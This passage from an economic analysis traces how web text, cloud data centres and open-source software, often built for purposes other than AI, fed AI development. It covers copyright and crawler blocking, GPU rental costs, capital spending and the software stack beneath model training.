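The result also depends on what developers would have used in place of the web. Books and Wikipedia made up 70 billion tokens of GPT-3's training data, 67 billion of them from books. With these sources alone, the cut in compute would have been 9-fold after one pass through the text and only about 1.2-fold after four (own calculations). For GPT-3, then, books could in principle have replaced most of the web. But the formula treats all text as equally useful, and books contain little code or casual conversation. OpenAI also found these books on the internet, and would otherwise have had to scan them or negotiate with publishers.

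If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, a 2,500-fold cut cancels out 5.3 years of growth and a 9-fold cut cancels out 1.5 years (own calculations). The actual delay could have been longer, because buying more chips does not produce more text.

Books would be a poorer substitute for web text today. Microsoft AI had about 600 billion tokens of books and journals, only 2% of the 30 trillion tokens it trained on.

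### Filtering and rewriting

Raw web pages make poor training data, and selecting the good ones takes a lot of AI-specific work. *Olmo 3* describes a collection that began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Removing spam, adult content, pages in other languages and badly formed text left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original number. A program then sorted these pages by topic and quality so that the developers could repeat the best ones and drop the worst.

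Some developers also have a language model rewrite the pages. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, released in 2024, contains 6.3 trillion tokens based on Common Crawl, including 1.9 trillion written by a model. The model rewrote poor pages in clearer prose and turned good ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reported in 2025 that a model trained on the rewritten text in its BeyondWeb dataset reached the same performance up to 7.7 times as fast as one trained on ordinary web text. The company sells this service, so the number is probably close to the best case.

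Rewritten text is still partly an outside input. When a model rewrites a page on repairing a bicycle pump, it changes the wording and order, but most of the facts still come from the page's writer. The model may add facts, but it mostly learned those from other people's text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats repeated, paraphrased and model-generated text as "derived tokens", made from an original collection, and finds that they become less effective as training grows. If that holds for the largest models, rewriting extends the supply of human text but doesn't replace it.

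It is difficult to say how much of the value of a rewritten web page comes from outside AI. The Shapley method would credit the page and the rewriting equally if the page were useless on its own, but developers can train on the original page, so its share is larger. Suppose a batch of pages is worth 60 points before rewriting and 100 after, and the rewriting model can produce nothing without the pages. The pages then get 80 points and the rewriting gets 20 (own calculation with invented values).

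An experiment by Microsoft AI suggests that variety in training data matters more as models grow. The company trained two models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens each, one on a mix heavy in science and the other on a mix heavy in code. The science-heavy model did better on scientific text at first, as small-scale tests had predicted, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two scientific sources that contained many near-copies. These sources made up 11.8% of the science mix and 0.3% of the code mix.

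### Commissioned answers and practice environments

After pretraining, developers rely more on data made for AI. To turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI paid people to write example answers and rank the network's answers. Developers now also hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult problems and check solutions. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, a company that organises such work, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024.

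A practice environment is a program that gives a model a task, lets it act, and checks the result. In a coding environment, the model might edit a faulty program and earn a reward if the repaired version passes tests. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 in this general way over thousands of steps, with separate specialist models for science, programming, and helpfulness and safety.

Even these environments often contain outside material. SWE-bench, a well-known 2023 test of programming ability, consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a user had reported a fault, a programmer had fixed it, and the project's own tests can check a new solution. Researchers have since built training environments the same way. They add the software that runs the task and gives the reward, but volunteers and companies had already written the program, the fault report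 and the tests.

Token counts understate the importance of this AI-specific data. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, which adds many mathematics and coding exercises, has 100 billion, less than 2% as many. Yet *Olmo 3* notes that such task data tends to have an "outsized impact" on test results. Token counts also don't reflect cost, since a thousand expert answers could cost a developer more than downloading a billion web pages.

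### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The paper projects that language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

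Training sets grew 100-fold from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 to MAI-Thinking-1's 30 trillion in 2026. At that pace, a single run would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2029, or between 2028 and 2031 across Epoch AI's interval (own calculation). The web will not grow fast enough to change these dates much. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes, citing Common Crawl's statistics, that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

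If developers ran out of existing human-written text to collect, they could no longer get more training text that way, as they mostly did from 2020 to 2026. Progress would continue, because they could still use better methods, rewritten text, practice environments and private data.

### Robots.txt and crawler blocking

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that automated visitors, called crawlers, should stay out of, though crawlers can ignore this request. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading servers.

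For years most websites had good reason to let crawlers in, because search engines sent them readers. A chatbot that answers the question itself may send none, so many sites changed their robots.txt files after ChatGPT appeared to restrict crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined the sites behind C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl. It found that by 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens and more than 28% of those from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each visit.

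Some developers' crawlers follow robots.txt, including Microsoft AI's, and the company also leaves out sites on a US government list of markets notorious for piracy. Common Crawl follows robots.txt too, so sites that block it, such as *The New York Times*, keep their new pages out of an archive that many developers depend on. Blocking does little about pages that developers copied years ago.

### Copyright and licences

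Books caused the sharpest conflict. *The Pile* (2021) describes a training collection that included Books3, a copy of a private file-sharing site's contents. According to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), Books3 held around 200,000 pirated books, most of them less than 20 years old and still in copyright. Meta used Books3 to train its first LLaMA model.

Authors and publishers argue that developers copied whole works without permission or payment and built products that compete with them. A model that can write thousands of cheap romance novels may hurt novelists even if it never repeats any of their sentences. Authors and publishers also argue that developers could have paid, since some now do. News Corp and Reddit, among others, have sold licences, and Reuters reported that Google's deal with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year.

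Developers argue that a model learns patterns from text without republishing it, much as a person learns to write by reading. In the United States they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without consent, especially when the copy serves a new purpose. They also say that no one could negotiate with the owners of billions of pages.

The first US rulings, in 2025, were mixed. In February, a court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own legal search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. All three were trial court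 decisions, which do not bind other courts and which higher courts can overturn.

European courts also disagreed in November 2025. A Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image generator did not contain copies of the pictures used to train it.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. If a typical book has 130,000 tokens, that is 2.3 cents per token. At that price, the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus would cost about $350 billion (own calculation). A piracy settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, and most web pages would be worth far less than a book. Still, this estimate supports the developers' point that they could not have paid book prices for the whole web, though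 they may have been able to pay for the books.

### The three tests

| Input | Who paid for most of it? | For what purpose? | Did a decision or rule consider its effect on AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text and photographs up to about 2022 | Writers, photographers, advertisers and donors | Human readers and viewers | Rarely |
| ImageNet's labels | Mostly research funders and universities | AI research | Probably, in funding decisions |
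| Common Crawl up to 2019 | Gil Elbaz | Web data for research and small companies | No sign of one |
| Public code up to about 2022 | Programmers and their employers | Making and sharing software | Rarely |
| Filtered and rewritten web text | Writers for the original, AI developers for the processing | Human readers, then AI | Increasingly, since 2023 |
| Commissioned answers and practice environments | AI developers | AI | Yes, for models sold in the European Union since August 2025 |

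Most web text was legally protected and still "ungoverned" in the sense used here. Copyright applied from the moment someone wrote a page, and robots.txt could keep crawlers away, but lawmakers and engineers had designed both for other problems. Japan is an exception because it changed its copyright law in 2018 to allow copying works for data analysis, partly to help AI developers.

Newer text can be subject to decisions about AI, such as a publisher's choice to block an AI crawler or sell a licence. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A web page from 2015 can therefore be an ungoverned input while a 2026 page on the same site is not, even if a developer trains on both.

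## Tracing data centres and cloud services

Training a model on trillions of tokens takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. Companies running search engines, online shops and social networks had already faced a similar problem, because no single computer could index the web or serve hundreds of millions of customers. By the time AI developers needed very large data centres, these companies had built them, written software to run them and begun renting them out by the hour. Since about 2024, however, companies have built the largest new sites specifically for AI.

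### Warehouse-scale computing

Google ran its search engine on thousands of cheap computers instead of a few expensive ones, so some were always broken. If a machine fails once every three years on average, a group of 1,000 has about one failure a day (own calculation). Google's engineers therefore wrote software that kept working when machines failed. The Google File System, described in 2003, normally stored three copies of all data on different machines. MapReduce, described in 2004, let a programmer spread one job over thousands of machines without managing each one.

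To count how often each word appears on the web, for example, MapReduce gives each machine a batch of pages. Each machine counts the words in its batch, and other machines then add up the counts for each word. If a machine stops responding, the software gives its batch to another machine.

Developers can divide up the training of a neural network in much the same way, but the machines have to combine their results many thousands of times instead of once. MapReduce was badly suited to that, so Google wrote new software for its 16,000-core experiment. Jeffrey Dean, who co-wrote MapReduce, also worked on the new software.

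This many exchanges also require a fast network. Coates and colleagues allowed 8 seconds for sending 250 million weights, which implies a speed of 1 gigabit a second. At 10 gigabits, which Amazon offered with its first rented GPUs, the same transfer would take 0.8 seconds, and at 50 gigabits only 0.16 seconds (own calculations). Facebook's GPU servers had 50-gigabit Ethernet by 2017. Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues report in *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* that this speed was enough to train image-recognition models across many machines, although engineers commonly assumed that such training needed special connections.

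In 2006 Google opened a data centre of its own design in The Dalles, Oregon, close to cheap hydroelectric power. In 2009 its engineers Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle called such a building a "warehouse-scale computer", because the owner designs and runs it as one machine.

### The first rentable GPUs

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006, through a service called EC2. By 2010, a customer could rent the equivalent of a supercomputer. Argonne National Laboratory reported that Amazon had linked 880 of its machines and measured 41.82 trillion operations a second, enough for 146th place in the world ranking of supercomputers. Renting all 880 machines at $1.60 an hour each would have cost about $1,400 an hour (own calculation).

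It is a little unclear who first rented out GPUs. Penguin Computing's *“Penguin on Demand” Extends Cloud Computing* announced a service with Nvidia's Tesla GPUs in August 2009. But in early 2010 a user wrote in *CUDA on demand offerings*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, that Penguin was still working with Nvidia to provide access to them. The same user had been trying out GTX 285 gaming cards rented from Sabalcore. PEER 1 Hosting followed in July 2010 with GPUs for 3D graphics. On 15 November 2010, AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type* announced Amazon's first GPU offering, a machine with two Tesla GPUs for $2.10 an hour.

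These companies had uses other than neural networks in mind. AWS's *Amazon Web Services Announces Amazon Cluster GPU Instances* (2010) mentions oil and gas exploration, graphics rendering and engineering design. Hemsoth (2010), in *GPU Supercomputing Arrives on Amazon's Cloud*, adds finance and climate modelling. The closest example to AI in Hemsoth's article is a project that used machine learning to study infectious diseases, which ran on CPUs rented from Amazon.

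Rented GPUs also had little to do with the early breakthroughs in deep learning, since Cireşan's and Krizhevsky's groups used gaming cards. Amazon did not update its rental machines for GPU computing until 2016, according to TOP500 (2016), though it had added one for graphics in the meantime. Google started renting out GPUs in February 2017, after Amazon and Microsoft. By then AI was an obvious use, and Feldman (2017) pointed out in *Google Rolls Out GPU Cloud Service* which of the GPU's speeds mattered for deep learning.

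### Renting or buying

*Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) describes how a small group used rented machines to train an image-recognition network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet. Howard's group, fast.ai, and a researcher from the US Department of Defense's innovation unit used 16 Amazon machines with eight V100 GPUs each, and the run cost about $40. It was 40% faster than Google's entry in a then-recent speed contest, which had used the same number of Google's own AI chips.

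The $40 figure is consistent with the contest's results. Stanford DAWN, the research project that ran the contest, lists a run of just under three hours on one such machine at $72.40, or about $24.50 an hour. At that rate, 16 machines for 18 minutes would cost $118. But Amazon sold spare capacity, known as spot instances, for around 70% less, which would reduce the cost to $35 (own calculations). Setting up the machines could easily account for the other $5.

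Buying would have cost far more. Engadget's *NVIDIA's first Volta-powered GPU sits in a $149k supercomputer* (2017) gives a price of $149,000 for Nvidia's own machine with eight V100s, so sixteen of these machines would have cost about $2.4 million. In a comment on Perils of Parallel's *The Cloud Got GPUs* (2010), a reader put the price of a computer similar to Amazon's at about $11,000. We calculated the break-even times below.

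| | Two Tesla M2050s, 2010 | Eight V100s, 2017–18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent per hour | $2.10 | $24.50 |
| Purchase price | about $11,000 | $149,000 |
| Constant use before buying is cheaper | 218 days | 254 days |

A laboratory that kept its GPUs busy all year was therefore better off buying them. Electricity and maintenance would lengthen the break-even time, and resale value would shorten it. At spot prices, the V100 machine would have taken 2.3 years to pay for itself, but Amazon could take a spot machine back at short notice.

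Renting also shortens the wait for results. One GPU for a week costs the same as 600 GPUs for 16 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes using public cloud*, so a researcher can try several ideas in a day instead of one a week. This assumes that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs. For one of Facebook's larger jobs, five times as many machines gave only four times the output, which raises the cost of each model by a quarter.

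Renting removed the up-front cost of small experiments, but it could not make the largest training runs affordable. Even at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the six million GPU-hours used for Apertus would cost $12 million (own calculation). Howard concluded that small groups could still compete with large companies and wrote that big results had never required big computers, but this has not held up well for language models.

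### Facebook's idle servers

Existing data centres, idle machines and profits from other businesses all helped AI, but accounts of the technology companies' advantage often don't distinguish between them. They need to be considered separately because only some of this help was a spillover.

Idle capacity is the easiest to classify. Facebook needs enough servers for its busiest hour, which leaves many of them nearly idle while users are asleep. Hazelwood and colleagues plotted the load on Facebook's servers over 24 hours in September 2017 and described the idle machines as "an enormous pool of compute resources" for jobs such as training.

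The machines differed in speed, so the scheduling software had to divide the work to keep fast ones from waiting for slow ones. Facebook's small servers shared network connections in groups of four, and a group could overload its connection if all four sent their corrections at once. When users came back in the morning, the software had to save the half-trained model and release the machines.

In 2017, Facebook was still developing a general system for this, but it already trained important models on ordinary servers. Every day, it used CPUs to train the models that chose posts for the News Feed. For face recognition, it trained a general model on GPUs, then used thousands of CPU servers to train a small model for each user.

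Using idle CPU servers probably helped Facebook more with ranking posts than with AI research. Facebook trained its image, speech and translation models on Big Sur (2015) and Big Basin (2017), GPU servers designed for AI. A Big Basin with eight V100s could do 126 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while one of the small CPU servers could do perhaps 1 trillion. If 10,000 of those CPU servers were idle for eight hours a night, they would add less computing than 30 Big Basins running all day, even if no time were lost to coordination (own calculation).

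Amazon's spot instances brought idle capacity to outsiders too. Howard's $40 run was cheap partly because other customers were not using the machines.

### Reused buildings and skills

Some older data centre sites now run AI. Epoch AI estimates that in April 2026 Google's site at The Dalles had AI computing capacity equal to about 110,000 H100 chips. Google has added buildings there since 2006, so the AI chips may not be in the original halls, but the land, power lines and experienced staff were useful either way.

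Earlier data-centre layouts could also hinder AI work. Facebook at first put all its production GPUs in one region, which made them easier to manage. It later concentrated most of its data in other regions, and had to spread the GPUs out to bring them closer to the data and to guard against the loss of a whole region.

Five companies that already ran large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their experience presumably helped, but they also had the most money. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built a large data centre quickly without having run a cloud business. In 2024 it opened Colossus 1, with about 100,000 GPUs, in a former appliance factory in Memphis. But it could buy servers and hire engineers from an industry that the cloud companies had built up, so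 its speed doesn't show that AI didn't need the cloud companies.

In the early 2010s, the most likely substitute for commercial data centres would have been government supercomputers. Hemsoth reports that China's Tianhe-1A had 7,168 Nvidia GPUs in November 2010, over 3,500 times as many as Krizhevsky and colleagues used for AlexNet two years later. Computing on that scale therefore existed outside search and shopping companies. But scientists had to apply for time on such machines, and a small group with an unfashionable idea might have waited a long time. Losing cloud services would probably have delayed small laboratories more than large ones.

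### Are advertising profits a spillover?

Google could pay for its 16,000-core experiment because it earned money from search advertising. Those who call this a spillover can point out that advertisers were paying to reach customers, not to develop neural networks. A company that sold only AI would have had to persuade investors to fund it years before it had much revenue. On this view, the popularity of search engines and social networks sped up AI by accident, much as the popularity of video games did.

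The objection is that gamers paid for a chip that researchers could then use, whereas advertising gave Google a profit that it could have spent on anything, including dividends. Its managers chose AI because they expected a return. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, said most of its $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was for infrastructure "to support our investments in AI". This case fits neither of the two kinds of spillover that Griliches described, because nobody bought a product for less than its value or borrowed an idea. If the origin of the money were enough to make something a spillover, a pension fund's stake in an AI company would count as a spillover from the industries where its pensioners had worked.

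The second argument is stronger. A data centre built to run AI is AI-specific, whichever of the company's products paid for it. But the profits matter for counterfactual delay, because companies that had them could invest early and on a large scale without borrowing.

That advantage is now running out. Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from their operations with their capital expenditure (spending on property and equipment). From 2023 to early 2026, operating cash grew 23% a year and capital expenditure grew 70%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in that quarter. If both trends continued for another two years, spending would be 1.9 times operating cash, and borrowing, savings or new shares would have to cover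 almost half of it (own calculation). Some of the operating cash now comes from AI customers, so the companies' other businesses fund an even smaller share of the spending.

### Data centres built for AI

The clearest turning point for the largest sites came in 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the largest AI data centre that August was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which Google had begun before ChatGPT existed. Colossus 1 overtook it within weeks, and the largest site's computing capacity has since doubled every seven months.

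Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana first in November 2026. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average (about 800). Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

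Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own electricity.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

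*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, warns that these totals include investment unrelated to AI. Amazon spends the most, but it also builds parcel warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. The totals can also leave out AI spending, because a company that rents a data centre may not report the building as capital expenditure. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

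Spending on AI computing is a narrower measure that excludes parcel warehouses. The newsletter Import AI reports economists' estimates that this spending rose in the US from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. It grew sixfold in two years, much faster than the big companies' total capital expenditure.

AI now brings business to the older cloud services. Amazon told investors that customers who invest in AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage.

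### Former cryptocurrency mines

AI later benefited from grid connections built for cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. This takes enormous amounts of electricity, so mining companies built sites with large grid connections where power was cheap. Their chips are useless for AI because they can do only one calculation, but their grid connections are useful because a new one can take years to get.

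From 2024, several cryptocurrency mining companies began converting sites for AI or putting up AI buildings beside the mining halls, for example at Denton in Texas, Marble in North Carolina, Helios in west Texas and Lake Mariner in New York State. AI chips need much better cooling, networks and backup power than mining machines, so the electricity supply was often the most valuable part they could reuse. CoreWeave, the cloud company that rents three of these sites, began by mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency mined with GPUs until it stopped relying on miners in 2022.

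By the end of May 2026, Denton, Marble and Lake Mariner together had computing capacity equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, and Helios was not yet running (own calculation from Epoch AI's estimates). The largest AI site at the time, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. Former cryptocurrency mines added useful capacity when power was scarce, but they came too late to affect the progress of the 2010s.

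### The three tests

| Input and period | Who paid for most of it? | For what purpose? | Did a decision or rule consider its effect on AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large data centres and their software up to about 2012 | Advertisers, shoppers and cloud customers | Search, shopping and social networks | No sign of one |
| Rented GPUs, 2009 to 2015 | Scientific, engineering and graphics customers | Simulation and rendering | No sign of one |
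| Facebook's idle CPU servers in 2017 | Advertisers | Serving users at busy times | No sign of one |
| Facebook's GPU servers, 2015 to 2017 | Facebook, from advertising profits | AI | No sign of a public rule |
| The largest new data centres since 2024 | Technology companies, AI customers and investors | AI | Yes, US orders since January 2025 |
| Cryptocurrency mines before conversion | Miners and their investors | Earning cryptocurrency | No sign of one |

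Planning and electricity rules for data centres dealt with matters such as land, noise and power supply rather than AI progress. In 2022, for instance, New York State restricted some cryptocurrency mines because of their emissions. The rules changed once governments wanted AI data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to offer land for them, and in July President Trump replaced that order with one to speed up their permits. Both orders aimed to advance AI. By contrast, a US proposal of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models.

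## Tracing open-source software

Training AI models requires software, most of which developers get free. Much of it is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code. Hobbyists and scientists wrote many of the older programs for their own purposes, while companies and universities wrote most of the newer ones for AI.

### The layers under one training run

The developers of Apertus trained it with Megatron-LM, a free program from Nvidia that splits a large language model across many GPUs. Megatron-LM runs on PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, and PyTorch runs on several older layers of software.

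A programmer can write one short line of Python, a general programming language, to multiply a batch of inputs by a layer's weights. When the program runs that line, PyTorch records the operation so that it can later calculate corrections to the weights. It also calls a matrix routine from cuBLAS, a library in Nvidia's CUDA software, which divides the work among the chip's arithmetic units. Linux, the operating system, manages the computer's memory, files and network connections. Compilers have already translated the parts of the software written in languages such as C++ into instructions the processors can run.

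Linus Torvalds started Linux for fun and released it in 1991. By 2017 it ran 90% of public cloud workloads and had 99% of the supercomputer market, according to figures cited in *From GitHub to GDP* (Korkmaz, Santiago Calderón et al.). LLVM, a set of compiler tools that Nvidia uses in its own compiler, came out of research at the University of Illinois. The matrix routines date back to 1979, when a group of US researchers published BLAS, a standard list of basic operations on vectors. Later versions added matrices. OpenBLAS carries out these operations on CPUs, and cuBLAS does so on Nvidia's GPUs.

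Python also began as a hobby. Guido van Rossum, who worked at a Dutch national research institute, wanted a project for the week around Christmas. Python is slow at arithmetic, so scientists used it to control faster programs. *Array Programming with NumPy* (Harris, Millman et al., 2020) traces this use to the mid-1990s, when a package called Numeric added grids of numbers to Python. Among its first users were fusion researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who used it to control programs written in C++. PyTorch works in much the same way, with Python code calling compiled code to do the arithmetic.

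Numeric could not handle the large images from the Hubble Space Telescope, so the institute that processed them wrote a replacement, Numarray. But Numarray was inefficient for small grids, and scientists had to choose between the two. As *SciPy 1.0* (2019) recounts, Travis Oliphant combined the best parts of both in 2005, and NumPy 1.0 followed in October 2006 with about 30 main contributors. Numarray had also added memory mapping, which lets a program read a small part of a huge file without loading the rest. Megatron-LM uses NumPy's version to read training text.

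NumPy runs only on CPUs, so it does little of the arithmetic in a training run. Its larger contribution was a notation for that arithmetic. Harris and colleagues note that newer libraries often copy NumPy's commands because users already know them.

| Layer | First purpose | Who paid at first | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux (1991) | A hobby, then general computing | Torvalds and other volunteers | Outside |
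| LLVM (2003) | Compiler research | Research funders | Outside |
| BLAS (1979) | Scientific computing | Universities and public laboratories | Outside |
| Python (1991) | General programming | Van Rossum and his employer | Outside |
| NumPy (2006) | Scientific data | Universities and research institutes, through their staff | Outside |
| CUDA and cuBLAS (2007) | General computing on GPUs | Nvidia | Outside, proprietary |
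| cuDNN (2014) | Neural networks | Nvidia | AI-specific, proprietary |
| Theano (about 2008) | Machine-learning research | Mostly public research funders | AI-specific |
| TensorFlow (2015) | Google's AI research and products | Google | AI-specific |
| PyTorch (2016) | AI research | Mostly Facebook | AI-specific |

### What the AI-specific layers added

NumPy counts as outside software, and the frameworks count as AI-specific. The frameworks mainly added automatic differentiation, a way for the computer to work out how the loss changes with each weight. For a single weight *w*, input *x* and target *y*, with loss (*wx* − *y*)², the derivative is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which takes only school calculus to find. For a network with a hundred layers, working by hand is slow and error-prone, and the researcher has to start again after every design change. A framework records each operation and then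 works backwards through the record, applying the rules of calculus.

Theano, from the University of Montreal, offered this to Python users years before the big companies did. Google was then using DistBelief, which had run its 16,000-core experiment. *TensorFlow* (2016) explains that researchers who wanted to try a new training method in DistBelief had to modify complicated C++ code. Google therefore wrote TensorFlow, in which the same change takes a few lines of Python. More than 60 Google teams used it within a year.

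General-purpose software was by then a poor substitute for software built for machine learning. The TensorFlow paper describes a training system built on Spark, a program for processing large datasets, that took 20 seconds to send out the weights and collect the corrections from five machines. TensorFlow could finish a whole training step on a larger cluster in as little as 2 seconds.

The same paper cites a measured gain from cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. Replacing version 2 with version 4, released about a year later, made several popular image-recognition networks run 2 to 4 times as fast. At Epoch AI's rate for GPU price-performance, hardware improvements would take two to five years to produce a gain of that size (own calculation). Library improvements can't continue at that pace, because a library can at best bring a chip up to its top speed. The test also covered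 only image networks.

### Why software is missing from spending figures

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The breakdown has no separate category for software. Developers pay nothing for Linux or PyTorch, and Nvidia recovers the cost of cuDNN through the price of its chips, which puts it in the hardware figure. The staff figure includes engineers who adapt or build on free software, but not the people elsewhere who originally wrote it.

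National statistics have a similar gap. According to Korkmaz and colleagues, the US accounts leave out software that people write in their own time, and do not separate companies' open-source work from their other software. To fill the gap, they counted lines of code on GitHub, estimated how long the code took to write, and multiplied that time by the cost of labour. The result for the United States in 2019 was $37.8 billion, equal to 7% of the official figure for all software investment (own calculation). Some of that amount is already counted in the official figure under other headings.

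### What free software is worth

The best-known valuation comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, sponsored the paper. The Decoder reports that the economists combined a survey of open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code behind companies' websites. Whitacre (2024) sets out the three results in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*.

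| Imagined situation | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Programmers rewrite every widely used package once | $4.15 billion |
| Every company rewrites every package it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| One firm rewrites each package and sells it to users | $177 million |

The highest figure is about 50,000 times the lowest (own calculation). Whitacre objects to the paper's emphasis on the $8.8 trillion because, if free software disappeared, firms would start selling replacements and few companies would write their own. That seems right, but the $177 million looks too low. It would recover only 4% of the $4.15 billion cost of rewriting the packages (own calculation), so firms would hardly do the work at those prices unless sales continued for decades.

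None of these figures is specific to AI. In a master's thesis at MIT, Langenkamp (2022) estimated that open-source machine-learning software would create about $30 billion of economic value that year, at least $100 for every dollar invested. That implies an investment of at most $300 million (own calculation). Surveys give much lower ratios for open source in general. Users surveyed for the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reported benefits 4.8 times their costs.

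An experiment gives more direct evidence that such tools matter. In *Nailing Prediction*, Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov restricted some teams' access to machine-learning libraries in a data-science contest. Teams with unrestricted access did 30% better on the same kind of loss that language-model developers use. But the experiment measures the effect of suddenly losing familiar tools, and in a world that had never had the libraries, people would have had years to build or buy alternatives.

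The value of researchers' time is easier to estimate for a single laboratory. Cottier and colleagues put the median cost of a person developing these models at $330,000 a year, including shares and overheads. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 such people, and that without free software they would spend a quarter of their time writing and repairing substitutes. The saving is then:

100 × 0.25 × $330,000 = $8.25 million a year

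The quarter is a guess. The saving would be $3.3 million if the true figure were a tenth, and $16.5 million if it were half (own calculations). Multiplying the saving by the number of laboratories in the world would repeat the mistake behind the $8.8 trillion figure, because laboratories could share the work.

### Why none of this gives a share of progress

We can put the same guess into the formula of Douglas and Verstyuk, which gives labour a weight of 0.8. Freeing a quarter of everyone's time makes the workforce 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as productive, so output rises by a factor of 1.33^0.8 = 1.26 (own calculation). But this rise happens only once. A study that starts in 2005 would include it, while one that starts in 2020 would include almost none of it, because nearly everyone already used these tools by then.

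Software also has no natural unit like operations per second, so it has no growth factor from which to calculate a log share. Doubling the lines of code may not improve the software. A separate factor for software would also count some gains twice, because they are already included in other factors. When cuDNN gets faster, a laboratory can do more operations with the same chips, so effective compute rises and the gain may be attributed to hardware. When PyTorch saves a researcher a week and the researcher uses that time to find a better method, the method counts as algorithmic efficiency.

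Estimating how much later AI progress would have come without the software is more informative, at least for individual projects. In 2016, Theano, TensorFlow, Torch, Caffe2 and MXNet all had many users, so losing any one of them would have caused little delay. Linux had substitutes too, including other free operating systems and commercial versions of Unix. Losing all free software at once would have caused much longer delays, and longer for some groups than others. Google had enough engineers to write its own framework twice. A university group might have spent a year or more on tools, or paid a company for them. I guess that the delay would have been months for the richest laboratories and years for many others, though nobody seems to have measured it.

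### The three tests

The software layers up to NumPy count as outside inputs because hobbyists, scientists and their employers paid for them, and few of those people had neural networks in mind. No rule at the time seems to have addressed the layers' effect on AI, so they were also ungoverned.

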